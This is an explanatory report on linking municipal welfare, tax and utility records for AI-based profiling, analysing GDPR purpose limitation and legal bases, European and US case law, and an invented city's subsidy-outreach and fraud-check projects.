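# Linking municipal databases for AI-based profiling: privacy, data protection and the governance of integrated social registries

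## Linked municipal records and the law that applies to them

Cities and welfare agencies keep records about the same residents in separate databases, which different offices built at different times for different purposes. One office records who has asked for help, another records what people earn, and a third maps which buildings have electricity and running water. Since the late 1990s, many governments have begun to link such records, partly so that people can apply for several benefits with one form and officials can check what applicants tell them. The linked records can also feed statistical models that predict, for instance, whether a household is missing out on a subsidy or making a false claim. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the bloc's main law on personal data, covers both linking the records and using them to make these predictions.

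### What each database contains

A social registry is a database of people or households and their circumstances, which agencies use to judge who may qualify for social programmes. *Global Insights on Social Registries* (Guven, Yeachuri and Almenfi, 2025), a World Bank survey of 131 countries, places it at the first stage of welfare administration, when officials reach out to people, register them and assess their needs. It therefore contains applicants as well as recipients, including people whom every programme has turned down. A typical entry records who lives in the household, what they earn and own, and sometimes what they consume. In 38 of the 52 countries for which the survey has this information, a central social agency such as a ministry runs the registry. Municipal staff may still collect much of the data. Brazil's national registry, for example, relies on social assistance centres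 in all the country's municipalities.

A tax authority or social security institution usually holds income records, which contain wages reported by employers, pensions, and income people declare themselves. These records cover formal jobs well but often miss cash work, and they often cover the previous year rather than the current one. An infrastructure map shows buildings, addresses, and their energy and water connections. The city's mapping office may own the base map, but utility companies, many of them private, hold the connection data. Even if the map contains no names, an address is usually enough to find the household.

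A linked dataset joins records from several databases about the same people, households or addresses. It lets officials draw conclusions that no single office collected the data to reach, and some of those conclusions will be wrong. Suppose a family registered two years ago as having no earnings, and the electricity contract at its address has since ended. Neither record is unusual on its own, but together they suggest that the family may be living without power, may have moved away, or may never have lived there. A tax record showing a salary from an employer in another town makes a move more likely, though no one has asked the family about any of this.

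### How far social registries have spread

As of 2024, 62 countries had working social registries, which covered 1.1 billion people, according to the World Bank's *Social Registries as Digital Platforms for Inclusive Service Delivery* (2025). Average coverage is about 41 percent of the population, with countries ranging from under 1 percent to 100 percent. In 29 of the countries, agencies use the registry for more than social protection, for example in health, education or job programmes. Brazil's registry, the Cadastro Único, connected 94.5 million people to more than 60 federal programmes in September 2025.

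The 62 countries counted by Guven and colleagues do not include every country that links records extensively. The survey covered few rich countries, and 72 of the 87 countries it left out are high-income. In parts of Europe and Central Asia, welfare offices keep no central store of household circumstances and instead fetch tax, vehicle, land or health data when someone applies. The survey counts this arrangement as a social registry only where the law lets agencies keep applicants' information and share it. Albania, North Macedonia and Uzbekistan are excluded, whatever their technical capacity, because their privacy laws do not allow this, particularly without the applicant's consent.

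Registries differ most in how current their data are. A static registry relies on periodic mass surveys, and people cannot join between rounds. A dynamic registry accepts applications at any time or draws updates from other government databases, and 23 of 59 countries now use this approach. Others combine the two methods. In static and mixed registries, the average gap between updates is 3.7 years, and delays often lengthen it. Of the 56 countries with data on links between databases, 26 have connected their registry to at least some others.

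Safeguards have spread less evenly than the registries. Guven and colleagues found data protection or privacy mechanisms in 34 of the 62 countries and none in 11, and had no information on the other 17. The count of 34 is generous because a "mechanism" could be anything from a national statute to a memorandum of understanding with beneficiaries.

### Four uses of a linked dataset

What a linked dataset does to a person depends on what officials do with the output, and four uses differ sharply here.

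Area planning intrudes least on individual privacy. For example, officials count the households in each district that lack a water connection and use the totals to decide where to lay pipe. The results don't need to include names, and some planning uses no personal records at all. In northern Uganda, satellite measurements of vegetation trigger a cash-for-work programme when drought is coming. A mistake in area planning puts a service in the wrong place, which affects the whole district.

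Offering people benefits they have not claimed singles them out, but to their advantage. Serbia's welfare system notifies people already on file about other benefits to which they are entitled. Adams's *Modernising Access to Social Protection*, a report by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), describes how parents in Estonia find an offer of family benefits on a government website within a week of registering a birth. If the system makes a mistake, a family either gets a pointless letter or gets none and is no worse off than it would have been without the system. The family also learns from the letter that someone has been looking at its circumstances, which not everyone will welcome.

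When officials use the data to decide eligibility, a wrong income figure can end a person's payment, or start one that the state later recovers. In most cases, the person has at least applied and expects an answer.

A person selected for investigation has no such expectation. Typically a model gives each recipient a risk score, a number used to rank people or households for attention, help or investigation, and staff start at the top of the list. Those they pick may have to produce documents, admit inspectors to their homes or wait while a payment is on hold, even if they have done nothing wrong. The Netherlands ran such a system, SyRI, until a court stopped it in 2020.

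The OECD's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence in Social Security* finds that fraud detection is already among the main uses of AI in social security in member countries, along with client support and back-office automation. Routine use of AI to find people who miss out on benefits is still uncommon.

### The case for linking, and the case against

The best argument for linking is that paperwork keeps poor people from getting help the law already grants them. In Catalonia, for example, a 2015 regional law obliges energy companies to keep supplying customers who cannot pay and who meet conditions such as low income. To check whether a customer qualified, the company had to notify the municipality, the municipality had to seek consent and gather documents on income and household composition from several authorities, and a social worker had to check the result by hand. The OECD counts five data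 exchanges and three consent steps in this process. By one estimate, more than half of eligible households did not receive the protection.

A public consortium then built a system that municipalities use for free. Each month the energy company sends a list of customers in arrears, and civil servants upload it. The system retrieves the household's data from other authorities, applies fixed rules and produces a filled-in report. It makes no predictions, so the same inputs always give the same answer, which makes a result easier to contest. The OECD credits the system with raising take-up. But the estimate of "more than half" comes from a 2023 video, and the OECD gives no matching figure for the period since, so the size of the gain is unknown.

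Since a 2012 change in the law, Canada's government has automatically enrolled people in the Old Age Security pension when it has enough data on their age and income. Adams reports that close to half of new pensioners now fill in no form.

Registries also need current data. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the Philippine registry was so out of date that officials had to register people for emergency aid on paper. Türkiye, which had a dynamic registry, went from covering half the population to 70 percent within weeks. Choosing beneficiaries without data is sometimes worse than using it. A Rwandan vice mayor told the World Bank that the choice used to rest often on local leaders' opinions or hearsay. The Bank supported that registry and has an interest in publishing her remark, but the problem she describes is real, and privacy does little for a family that gets no benefit because the village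 head dislikes them.

Linked records can also do harm. In *Implementation Guide*, written for a board of United Nations agencies, donors and civil society groups, Ferro, Wagner and Stein-Kaempfe (2024) warn that welfare programmes without data protection may expose people to harm, stigma or discrimination. Guven and colleagues, who favour linking, grant that each new connection opens the records to more people and so raises the potential for misuse. Linking also spreads errors. A wrong income figure spoiled only one claim when every programme kept its own file, but in a registry that serves 60 programmes it can spoil claims to all of them, and the person may never learn where the mistake began. Adams worries that people come to depend on automated processes that they cannot see into or hold to account. People who need the money also cannot easily refuse to hand over their data.

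Before a Catalan municipality can see the income data of other family members, each of them must explicitly agree. This protects an adult daughter who doesn't want the city to read her tax file, but a single unanswered request can also leave the household without electricity. The Catalan consortium has proposed presuming consent for essential benefits only, with a right to opt out. This seems a reasonable compromise for preventing power cuts, but a poor precedent for other purposes.

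The public is lukewarm about using AI to help process and approve benefit applications. In an OECD survey across 27 countries, 40 percent of respondents thought this was good for users.

Two things follow, I think it fair to say of this evidence, for anyone who has to choose.

The gains all come from helping people claim benefits, so using linked records for fraud checks needs separate evidence. A city can get much of the gain without permanently storing everyone's circumstances, since Catalonia's system fetches data for one household at a time, after it has fallen into arrears.

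### The terms of European law

Article 4 of the GDPR defines the main terms, and the wording here follows *CHAPTER I*, the copy published by Luxembourg's data protection authority, the CNPD. Personal data means any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. Identification can be indirect, through a number or a location, so the record of a water connection is personal data once someone can link the address to the person who lives there. If the city replaces names with codes that it can reverse, the records are pseudonymised but remain personal data in the city's hands.

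The regulation's definition of processing includes the "alignment or combination" of data, so linking databases is regulated even before anyone looks at the result. Profiling is automated processing of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person, such as their economic situation, reliability or behaviour. A score for suspected fraud clearly fits this definition, as does a prediction that a household is poor enough for a subsidy, even if the purpose is to help.

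A controller decides, alone or jointly with others, why and how data are used, and a processor handles data on the controller's behalf. Ferro and colleagues point out that in most legal frameworks, whether a body is a controller depends on the facts, whatever a contract calls it. A software firm that joins files on a city's instructions is a processor. If the firm starts using the files to improve a product it sells elsewhere, it is deciding on its own purpose and takes on a controller's duties for that use.

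The European Commission's *Principles of personal data processing under the GDPR* lists seven principles. The first, lawfulness, fairness and transparency, requires a controller to have a legal basis for processing data and to deal openly with the people concerned. Purpose limitation bars it from using data for a purpose incompatible with the one stated at collection. Data minimisation limits it to the data that the purpose requires. Accuracy obliges it to correct or erase wrong data, and storage limitation to stop keeping data in identifiable form when the purpose no longer requires it. Integrity and confidentiality require it to keep data secure. Accountability requires it to be able to demonstrate, with documentation, that it complies with the other six principles.

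These rules are under revision. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the member states' governments had settled their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. That position would keep the current definition of personal data and clarify pseudonymisation, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). Negotiations with the European Parliament were to begin once the Parliament had agreed its own position.

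### An invented city

This example uses an invented city of 200,000 residents in an EU member state. Its welfare department keeps a social registry of 30,000 of them, or 15 percent. The national tax authority holds 140,000 income records for residents. The city's mapping office has a map of addresses, and the utility companies supply data on energy and water connections for it.

The invented city is considering two uses for linked records. Use A would find households that qualify for an energy subsidy but do not receive it, so the welfare department can write to them. Use B would select benefit recipients for fraud checks. The city would be the controller for both, because it decides why and how to join the records. Any contractor that joined them on the city's instructions would be a processor. The tax authority stays responsible for its own files and for deciding whether to hand them over.

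The 140,000 income records cover at most 140,000 people, so at least 60,000 residents of the invented city have none. Many are children, and others work for cash or have no taxable income. Some residents only appear to have no record because theirs is under a misspelt name. Under use A, a program that treats every blank as zero income will send subsidy letters to some comfortable households. Under use B, it will miss a recipient who is paid in cash, because the blank matches the "no earnings" on the claim, but flag one whose small declared wage does not quite match.

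The projects also affect different people. Households that miss a subsidy have often never registered for anything, so use A gives the city a reason to examine the records of the 170,000 residents outside its registry. Use B can be limited to people who already receive a benefit. It therefore involves far fewer people than use A, but it is the harsher project, and these people are the least able to withstand a mistake. Once the invented city has built the linked dataset for use A, it needs little more for use B than a list of who receives which benefit.

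## Setting the purpose and the legal basis under European law

A city could use a dataset it built to find subsidies that residents have missed to select people for fraud checks instead, and little but the law prevents this. The main legal barrier is purpose limitation, which ties data to the purpose stated when it was collected. A public body also needs a legal basis, a ground in law that permits the particular use. A project can meet one of these requirements and fail the other. Purpose limitation is older than the GDPR, and a German census ruling contains one of the clearest explanations of why it exists.

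### The 1983 census judgment

In 1983 West Germany planned to survey its whole population and fine anyone who refused to answer. The questions covered religion, main source of income, work, housing and heating. Before the count began, citizens complained to the Federal Constitutional Court. The court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 15 December 1983* upheld the questions, subject to extra safeguards, but struck down the provisions that let authorities reuse the answers for administration.

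The judges derived from the constitution a right to "informational self-determination", under which people decide, in principle, who learns what about them and for what use. They reasoned that computers now allowed an authority to keep a record indefinitely, retrieve it in seconds and combine it with others in "integrated information systems". This could produce a nearly complete personality profile, and the person it described could control neither its accuracy nor its use. No item of data was trivial any longer, because its importance depended on what other data it could be combined with. The judges also worried that people who suspected the authorities were recording them might change their behaviour, for example by staying away from a demonstration, and they considered this a loss to democracy as well as to the individual.

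The state may restrict the right for an overriding public interest, through a clear and proportionate statute with safeguards. The legislature must specify precisely what records that still identify people may be used for, and authorities may not stockpile such records for purposes not yet defined. The rules for statistics are looser because nobody can list in advance every question that a census will help to answer. But statistical offices must keep the answers confidential, store names and addresses separately, delete them early and anonymise the rest as soon as they can.

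One provision the court struck down would have let municipalities correct their population registers from the census forms. Parliament had anticipated the objection and banned any measure against a person based on the answers. The court found that this ban "falls short" because registration offices had to share their data with other authorities, so nobody could foresee where an answer would end up. Another provision would have given municipalities individual records without names, for purposes such as local planning and environmental protection. The court struck it down because the statute did not make clear whether these purposes were statistical or administrative. A city that only promises never to use its linked dataset against anyone offers much the same safeguard that the court found inadequate in 1983.

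The court upheld the census itself partly because its answers could not be joined to other authorities' records. It wrote that its assessment would have been different if a uniform personal identifier had made that possible. It also rejected combining the registers the state already held as an alternative to a census, because this would not have been less intrusive. Germany's censuses since 2011 have drawn on registers, so that part of the reasoning is dated, but it is still a useful check on the common argument that linking is less intrusive because nobody has to fill in a form.

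### What Articles 5 and 6 require

Article 5(1)(b) of the GDPR requires controllers to collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate" purposes. A purpose such as "improving welfare services" specifies very little. It would cover both a subsidy letter and a fraud inspection, and nobody could later say that a new use was incompatible with it.

Article 6(1) of the GDPR lists six legal bases for processing personal data. The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, has held that processing must have one of these bases and also comply with the principles in Article 5, unless a law restricts these duties under Article 23.

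A city will mostly rely on two of the six legal bases in the GDPR. Legal obligation, in Article 6(1)(c), applies when a law requires the processing, for instance by requiring a welfare office to check income before it pays. Public task, in Article 6(1)(e), applies when the processing is necessary for a task in the public interest or for exercising official authority, and it gives the office more choice of methods. Consent is a poor substitute. Recital 43, in the GDPR's explanatory preamble, warns against relying on it where a public authority has much more power than the person whose data it processes.

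Both bases require a law beyond the GDPR itself. Under Article 6(3), the obligation or task must come from EU or national law, which must pursue a public interest and be proportionate to it. That law may also specify which data an office can process, about whom and for how long, and to whom the office may disclose them.

It is harder to say how much of this detail the law needs. Under Recital 45, a single law can cover several operations. Under Recital 41, the measure need not have gone through parliament, but it must be clear and precise, and people must be able to foresee how it will apply to them. In *Data-driven Public Administration and the GDPR*, Mikiver and Siitam discuss a provision of Estonia's Administrative Procedure Act that they consider not detailed enough for mass screening. It lets authorities process personal data on any circumstances necessary for the proceedings in a matter.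 That may be enough for an official dealing with one application, but an official who screens thousands of people has no "matter" yet and is looking for one.

### When the purpose changes

Article 6(4) allows personal data to be used for a new purpose if the person consents, a law authorises the new use, or the controller can show that the new purpose is compatible with the old one. A law that authorises an incompatible use must be a necessary and proportionate way to protect one of the objectives in Article 23(1), which include taxation and social security.

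Compatibility is a judgement that the controller makes and must be able to defend. The five factors, quoted in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Case C-77/21 Digi* (2022), are:

- any link between the old purpose and the new one
- the context of collection, especially what people could reasonably expect given their relationship with the controller
- the nature of the data
- the consequences for the people concerned
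- the safeguards, such as encryption or replacing names with codes

Because the GDPR assigns no weights to these factors, two careful officials can reach different conclusions, and a careless one can usually find that the project may go ahead.

Legal scholars disagree about how Articles 6(3) and 6(4) of the GDPR fit together. Alexander Roßnagel, whose commentary Mikiver and Siitam discuss, argues that a legislature should use Article 6(3) for purposes compatible with the original one and Article 6(4) for incompatible ones. Others think that Article 6(4) does not by itself give a power to legislate. Mikiver and Siitam side with an analysis that Mikiver wrote for Estonia's justice ministry, under which a state may legislate for a changed purpose if the purpose is listed in Article 23(1) and the law is proportionate. The dispute matters more to legislators than to cities, because under all these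 readings a city cannot authorise an incompatible use through its own project plan.

Article 23 also lets a law restrict people's rights, including the right to be told about the processing. Such a law must specify matters such as the data it covers, the extent of the restriction and the safeguards against abuse. German tax law, for example, bars publishing details of risk-management systems where this could endanger uniform and lawful taxation. A fraud unit will often want similar secrecy so that people cannot learn how to avoid its checks, but an office that writes to people about a subsidy has no comparable reason for it.

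Article 9 prohibits processing data on health, ethnic origin, religion and certain other sensitive matters unless an exception applies, and the controller must also satisfy Article 6. One exception covers duties and rights under social security and social protection law, and another covers substantial public interest. Both require a law that provides safeguards. A social registry that records disability clearly falls under Article 9, but linked data can also fall under it if they allow sensitive facts to be inferred. In a Lithuanian case in 2022, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the article covers data that indirectly disclose a person's sexual orientation. By the same logic, a list of payments to a clinic may count as health data even if it is labelled "transactions".

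### Statistics and research

The GDPR distinguishes statistics from administration much as the German judges did. Under Article 5(1)(b), reuse for statistics or research does not count as incompatible with the original purpose if the controller follows Article 89(1), which requires safeguards, in particular to keep the data to a minimum. The controller must use data that no longer identify anyone if the work can be done with them. A city can therefore use registry and tax data to count the low-income households without a gas connection in each district, without having to show that the count is related to the purposes for which the data were collected. It still needs a legal basis, and the tax authority still needs the power to hand over the data.

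Under Recital 162, the result of statistical processing is aggregate data, and nobody may use that result, or the personal data behind it, to support measures or decisions about a particular person. The law relaxes purpose limitation for statistics on this condition, because no one's treatment is supposed to depend on what their own record contains. Without the condition, any office could call its analysis statistics and then act on the findings person by person, which would leave little of purpose limitation.

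Predictive models can fall on either side of this boundary. An analyst might use linked records to learn which combinations of income, household size and energy use go with unclaimed subsidies. The resulting formula is an aggregate result, and publishing it in a report on take-up is statistics. Applying it to one household to decide whether to write to it or inspect it supports a measure about particular people. The recital's wording covers a helpful letter as well as an inspection. Sending inspectors to every flat in one building because its totals look odd is a borderline case. A recital guides interpretation and does not bind in the way an article does, but a city that justified individual risk scores as statistics would have a weak case.

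Under recital 159 of the GDPR, if research findings give reason for further measures in the interest of the person concerned, the regulation's general rules apply to those measures. A university team may therefore discover a pattern under the research provisions, but the city needs an ordinary purpose and legal basis to act on it.

### What the Court of Justice has required

Smaranda Bara and other self-employed Romanians had declared their income to the tax authority, which passed the figures to the National Health Insurance Fund. The fund then demanded unpaid contributions. Romanian law let public bodies send data to the fund to establish who was insured, but this covered names, identity numbers and addresses, not income. Only a protocol between the two agencies set out what they would transfer and how.

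The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the judgment, *Persons whose personal data are subject to transfer and processing between two…* (2015), explains why this was not enough. The tax authority had to inform people before transferring their data. The fund had to tell them why it was processing the data, which categories it held, and that they could see and correct their data. The protocol could not restrict these duties, because only a legislative measure could do so.

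The duty is only to inform people, not to ask their permission. Advocate General Pedro Cruz Villalón, who advised the Court in the case, considered consent unnecessary, according to Agence Europe's *No permission needed for public institutions to share personal data* (2015). The Court was applying the directive that preceded the GDPR. Article 14(5)(c) of the GDPR now exempts a receiving body from giving notice where a law expressly provides for it to obtain the data and protects people's legitimate interests. A well-drafted statute can therefore remove the duty to give notice, which the Romanian protocol could not do. A city may still be wise to give notice, since people who know about a link can correct a wrong figure before it costs them money.

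A second case, C-175/20, concerned how much data an authority may request. Latvia's tax authority wanted data on people who advertised cars on a website, to look for tax evaders. It asked the company running the site for direct access or monthly deliveries, with no end date. It relied on a tax law that obliged advertising services to supply, on request, whatever information they had on taxable advertisers. The company refused and went to court.

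Wahl's summary of the judgment of 24 February 2022, *CJEU Rules on Scope of GDPR for Tax Authority Requests* (2022), notes that the GDPR does not rule out such requests in principle. However, according to *Information requested by the tax authorities* (2022), an analysis by the law firm Eubelius, an authority must state its specific purposes in the request unless a precise law already orders the transfer. Stating them allows the company and the courts to check whether the transfer is lawful. The authority may not collect data indiscriminately or over a longer period than it strictly needs, and it bears the burden of proof. The Court left the Latvian judges to decide whether this request met the conditions.

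Mikiver and Siitam regret how much the ruling left open. The Court of Justice did not explain why Article 6(4) played no part in its reasoning. It also seemed to accept a fairly general statute if a well-reasoned request supplies the missing detail. Because the Latvian court had asked only about the request, the Court of Justice did not rule on how the authority could analyse the data once it had them.

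Mikiver and Siitam argue that that analysis needs its own law, with detailed limits set by the legislature, because screening large numbers of people to select some for scrutiny is a broad invasion of privacy. They rely on court rulings about surveillance and phone records. The comparison is imperfect because, as they acknowledge, criminal proceedings generally intrude more deeply than administrative ones. They can still point to a 2023 decision by the German constitutional court, which accepted the Hesse police's aim of analysing data to fight serious crime but found the rules authorising it too general. Their argument is persuasive for fraud checks on people who live on benefits, because these people can lose their rent money without any criminal charge.

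### The two uses in the invented city

The table applies the five factors to the invented city's two projects.

| Factor | Use A: subsidy letters | Use B: fraud checks |
|---|---|---|
| Link between purposes | Fairly close for the registry, weak for tax and utility records | Close for the registry, which exists to judge eligibility; weak for utility records |
| Context and expectations | 170,000 residents are outside the registry, and many have never dealt with the welfare department | Recipients expect checks on what they declare, though hardly on their water use |
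| Nature of the data | Income and energy connections | The same, plus benefit history |
| Consequences | A letter, or no letter | An inspection, a payment on hold or a demand for repayment |
| Safeguards | The tax authority can answer yes or no and keep the income figure to itself | Staff can review each case and hear the person first, but some harm remains |

Use A is weaker on what residents expect. People who claim a benefit expect the office to check their claim, but a resident who has never asked for help may be surprised that the welfare department knows anything about their income. The advantage of Use A is in its consequences, since a mistaken letter does much less harm than a mistaken inspection.

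For use A, the invented city needs a national law that gives its welfare department the task of telling people what they can claim. If the law also lets the tax authority disclose whose income is below the subsidy threshold, the city need not argue about compatibility. Without such a provision, the tax authority would have to decide whether disclosure was compatible with collecting tax. Disclosure is easier to justify because the consequences are mild and the authority would give only a yes-or-no answer. But taxpayers had no choice about reporting their income, and national rules on tax secrecy may forbid disclosure anyway. The authority could reasonably refuse and ask for a clearer law.

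Use B contains two activities. Comparing the income on a claim with the tax record is close to the purpose of running the benefit. Ranking recipients by a risk score that draws on water use is much further from anything they were told, and its consequences are severe, so the invented city should not attempt it without a statute authorizing it. If the fraud unit also wants to delay notice or conceal its indicators, the statute must satisfy Article 23. Article 22 also limits decisions made without human involvement. A legitimate aim may not be enough to make the project lawful, since the Dutch court that stopped SyRI accepted that fighting fraud was one.

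The two uses also justify requests of different sizes. If every benefit recipient in the invented city is in its registry, use B concerns at most 30,000 people. A request for all 140,000 income records would then include at least 110,000 about people who receive no benefit, or nearly four in five. After C-175/20, the city would have to prove that it needed those records, and it is hard to see how it could. A broader request is easier to justify for use A because eligible households could be anywhere, but the tax authority can still remove the high incomes before sending the data.

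Suppose the invented city builds the linked dataset for use A, and a year later its fraud unit asks for a copy. The approval for use A does not extend to this request, so the city has to write down the new purpose, find a law that covers it and repeat the compatibility test for each source. It must also inform people before the new processing starts, unless a law exempts it. If the tax authority released its answers for subsidy letters only, the city has to ask the authority again.

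Reuse can also begin with a single case. An official preparing subsidy letters may notice that a household registered as having no earnings has a salary on its tax record. Forwarding the case to the fraud unit will seem natural, and national law may require it. The invented city should settle whether such cases will be forwarded before it sends the first letter, because people will avoid an outreach programme that reports them. As the 1983 judgment suggests, an internal rule against forwarding gives little protection if another agency can demand the file.

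Mistakes about purpose tend to be visible in the paperwork. The stated purpose may be broad enough to fit any project, the request may have no end date, or the only list of transferred data may be in an agreement between two offices, as in Romania. Another warning sign is a complaint from residents who first heard of the link when they received a demand for money. The city may lose the data as a result of these mistakes. In a case involving a Hungarian municipality, the Court of Justice ruled that a data protection authority can order the deletion of unlawfully processed data even if nobody affected has requested it, as Agence Europe reported.

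### Finland's dispute over bank records

Finland is currently debating how precisely a law must describe such a power. An amendment to the country's act on health and social welfare client data came into force on 16 January 2026. It allows Kela, the national social security institution, to obtain financial data on social assistance applicants and recipients without their consent, including from banks and the tax authorities. Kela may request the data only if it cannot otherwise decide the case and has reasonable cause to suspect that the person gave fraudulent or insufficient information, and it must notify the person first.

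The government proposed the change in September 2025 as part of a wider reform of social assistance, which Kela said would bring stricter requirements. Kela described the data provisions as improving the exchange of information between authorities. The conditions in the law suggest that the provisions are meant for cases where an official doubts an applicant's bank statement and cannot decide without a reliable one. Otherwise, the official would have to pay on trust or refuse someone who may be destitute.

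*New Finnish Social Welfare Laws Raise Human Rights Concerns* (2026), a joint statement by the European Disability Forum and the campaign group Privacy International, criticises the law for not saying what counts as reasonable suspicion. It adds that spending, tax and credit records give insight into almost every part of a person's life, so an official looking for undeclared income may infer a health condition, rightly or wrongly. Finnish disability organisations fear that data could eventually reach companies and affect people's insurance, though the statement gives no evidence that this has happened.

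The statement also cites Finland's Deputy Parliamentary Ombudsman, Maija Sakslin, who found that a bill on cameras and other monitoring technology in the homes of social care clients was too broad and imprecise for a restriction of fundamental rights. That bill is separate, so her opinion is not evidence against the power to obtain bank records.

The Finnish law limits the purpose of data requests better than its critics acknowledge. It ties each request to one undecided claim, unlike the open-ended Latvian demand, and the advance notice avoids the main fault in Bara. The critics' objection about suspicion is stronger. If a high risk score counted as reasonable cause, Kela could screen all claimants by computer and then request the bank records of those with the highest scores, even though the law describes a power for individual cases. Parliament could prevent this by stating in the act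 that a score alone is not reasonable cause.

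## Legal authority to link records outside the European Union

The United States has an older test similar to the GDPR's compatibility test, but it binds federal agencies and barely applies to cities. Other governments authorise links in quite different ways. For example, Britain lists the permitted purposes in regulations, and Indonesia's president instructed his ministries to merge their files.

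### The Privacy Act and computer matching in the United States

In the 1960s, officials in Washington proposed a data centre that would combine what separate agencies knew about each person, probably filed by Social Security number. Public outcry led to hearings and then to the Privacy Act of 1974, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia recounts in *League of Women Voters v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security* (2026). The Act bars federal agencies from disclosing a person's record without consent, even to each other, unless an exception applies. One exception is "routine use", meaning a use compatible with the purpose for which the record was collected. An agency must publish its routine uses in a notice describing the database, and the public has at least 30 days to comment on a new one. The definition has no equivalent of the GDPR's five factors, so the agency has more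 room to decide what counts as compatible.

The Privacy Act left US federal agencies room to link records, and they used it. In 1977, the federal welfare department compared government payrolls with welfare rolls to find employees receiving improper payments. By 1988, a House committee knew of no match that the Act's limits on disclosure had prevented, according to Ortiz's (2022) Congressional Research Service report, *Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act*.

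Congress passed the Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act that year. The Act regulates how agencies match records, but their power to do so must come from another law. It covers computerised comparisons used to check eligibility for federal benefits, enforce programme rules or recover payments, and some that use federal staff records. Before sharing records, the agencies must sign a written agreement that states the justification for the match, any estimated savings, every data element, the approximate number of records, and the start and end dates. They must send the agreement to two congressional committees, wait 30 days and make it available to the public. It expires after 18 months, and the agencies can renew it for one more year if nothing about the match changes. The Latvian tax authority's request could not have met these terms because it was open-ended.

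Each participating federal agency needs a Data Integrity Board, a panel of its senior officials that approves agreements and reviews existing matches every year. The inspector general, the agency's internal watchdog, sits on the board but may not chair it.

The most important protection for a benefit recipient applies after the match. Before an agency stops, cuts or refuses a payment because two records disagree, it must verify the information and give the person a chance to contest it. In the invented city's use B, if a tax record showed a wage for someone who had claimed to have no earnings, the agency would have reason to investigate but would continue the payment in the meantime.

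The 1988 Act has large gaps, however. It exempts statistics and research, some tax and law enforcement work, and some matches by inspectors general looking for fraud. It also leaves out manual comparisons and data from private companies. Its scope is also unclear. When Congress's audit office reviewed seven agencies in 2014, officials at three thought the Act covered only comparisons of whole databases, so looking up one applicant at a time needed no agreement. Officials at three other agencies thought such lookups did need one. The auditors partly blamed unclear guidance from the White House budget office.

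### How far the federal rules reach cities

The matching rules apply to a city when it exchanges records with a federal agency for a purpose they cover. The Indian Health Service's copy of the statute, *Privacy Act 1974*, defines "non-Federal agency" to include any local government that receives federal records for matching. The city does not have to set up a board, but it must sign an agreement. It may not copy or pass on the federal records unless doing so is required by law or essential to the match.

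If the invented city were in the United States, it could therefore link its own social registry to its address map without involving either act. State law would govern the link, along with any confidentiality rules attached to federally funded programmes. Federal matching rules would matter only if the city wanted to compare its list with federal records, such as a benefit file.

One part of the Privacy Act applies directly to cities. A local agency that asks for a Social Security number must say whether the person has to give it, what authority the agency has to ask and how it will use the number. The Act also forbids agencies from denying a benefit to someone who withholds the number, but Congress later let states and cities require it for public assistance, so welfare applicants lose much of this protection.

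### The order against "information silos"

On 20 March 2025, President Donald Trump signed *Executive Order 14243* (2025), which presents barriers between government databases as a source of waste. Its stated aims are to reduce duplication and detect overpayments and fraud. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), agency heads must share and consolidate unclassified records within and between agencies. They must also secure "unfettered access" to data from every state programme that receives federal money, including data in outside companies' databases.

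The 1988 Act requires agencies to justify each match separately, whereas the order treats sharing as justified and directs agencies to remove obstacles to it. But a president cannot amend a statute by order, so the Act's rules still apply. In December 2025, Representative Erin Houchin introduced *H.R. 6749* (2025) in the U.S. House of Representatives, a bill that would write the order into law.

The dispute over SNAP, the federal food aid programme, shows what the order means for states, which decide who qualifies for the aid and keep the applications. In May 2025, the Department of Agriculture asked every state for the names, birth dates, addresses and Social Security numbers of everyone who had applied for or received food aid since January 2020. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *State of California v. United States Department of Agriculture*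 (2026), a coalition of states and the District of Columbia sued, although one of them, Nevada, had already handed over its data. The department threatened to withhold up to $338 million a quarter from California alone. In November it asked again, this time also seeking data on income, assets and immigration status.

Judge Maxine Chesney has blocked the threatened cuts to the suing states' funding, except Nevada's, while the case continues. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of California v. United States Department of Agriculture* summarises her reasons. The food aid statute limits disclosure to people directly connected with running assistance programmes, and the department had publicly indicated that it would share the data more widely. She also read the statute as allowing, but not requiring, states to hand over the records. In February 2026 she added that the department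 first had to agree a data security protocol with the states, which it had not done. These findings concern who is likely to win, and she has not yet given a final judgment. They rest on one programme's confidentiality clause, which has so far protected applicants better than the general privacy law.

The federal government has since sued Kentucky, Michigan, Minnesota and Pennsylvania for their records. In August 2026, the California court declined to stop those suits because the statute requires each enforcement case to be filed where the state agency is located, as Mealey's reported in *States, D.C. Can't Enjoin 4 USDA SNAP Data Suits Despite Issue Overlap* (2026). A judge in Michigan has paused the case there until the California court rules on the central question, according to Law360's *Feds' Mich. SNAP Records Fight Paused Pending Calif. Ruling*.

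States have had more success than the people whose data is shared in getting courts to block the sharing early. The US health department plans to give information on aid recipients to other agencies, including the Department of Homeland Security. A New York judge refused to block this because the nonprofits that sued had not shown that recipients faced irreparable harm, according to Law360's *NY Judge Won't Block HHS Sharing Of Aid Recipients' Info*. States can show a judge how much money they will lose, but a family worried about where its address will end up has little evidence of harm until someone misuses the address.

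Winning in court after records have been shared may not help much either. In October 2026, a federal court in New York ruled that the government's personnel office (OPM) had broken the law by giving millions of employees' records to DOGE, the administration's cost-cutting team. Trujillo (2026) reports in *Victory! Court Rules OPM Data Disclosure to DOGE Is Unlawful* that the court will decide on a remedy later. The court can order copies deleted, but that would not undo what people learned from them.

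### The Supreme Court and the citizenship database

The most consequential American ruling so far arose from a separate order on elections. Since 1986, agencies have used a Homeland Security system called SAVE to check the immigration status of applicants for public benefits. In May 2025, the government connected it to Social Security records and opened it to bulk searches of voter rolls. A state or local office uploads names with birth dates or Social Security numbers, the Social Security Administration looks for matches, and SAVE either confirms citizenship or returns a request for more information. If SAVE still cannot confirm citizenship, the office has to ask the voter for proof.

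Judge Sparkle Sooknanan set aside the expanded SAVE system in June 2026. She found that it violated the confidentiality rules of the Social Security Act and the Privacy Act's limits on disclosure, and that the agencies knew the citizenship data were unreliable. Some citizens had lost their voter registration after SAVE wrongly identified them as non-citizens.

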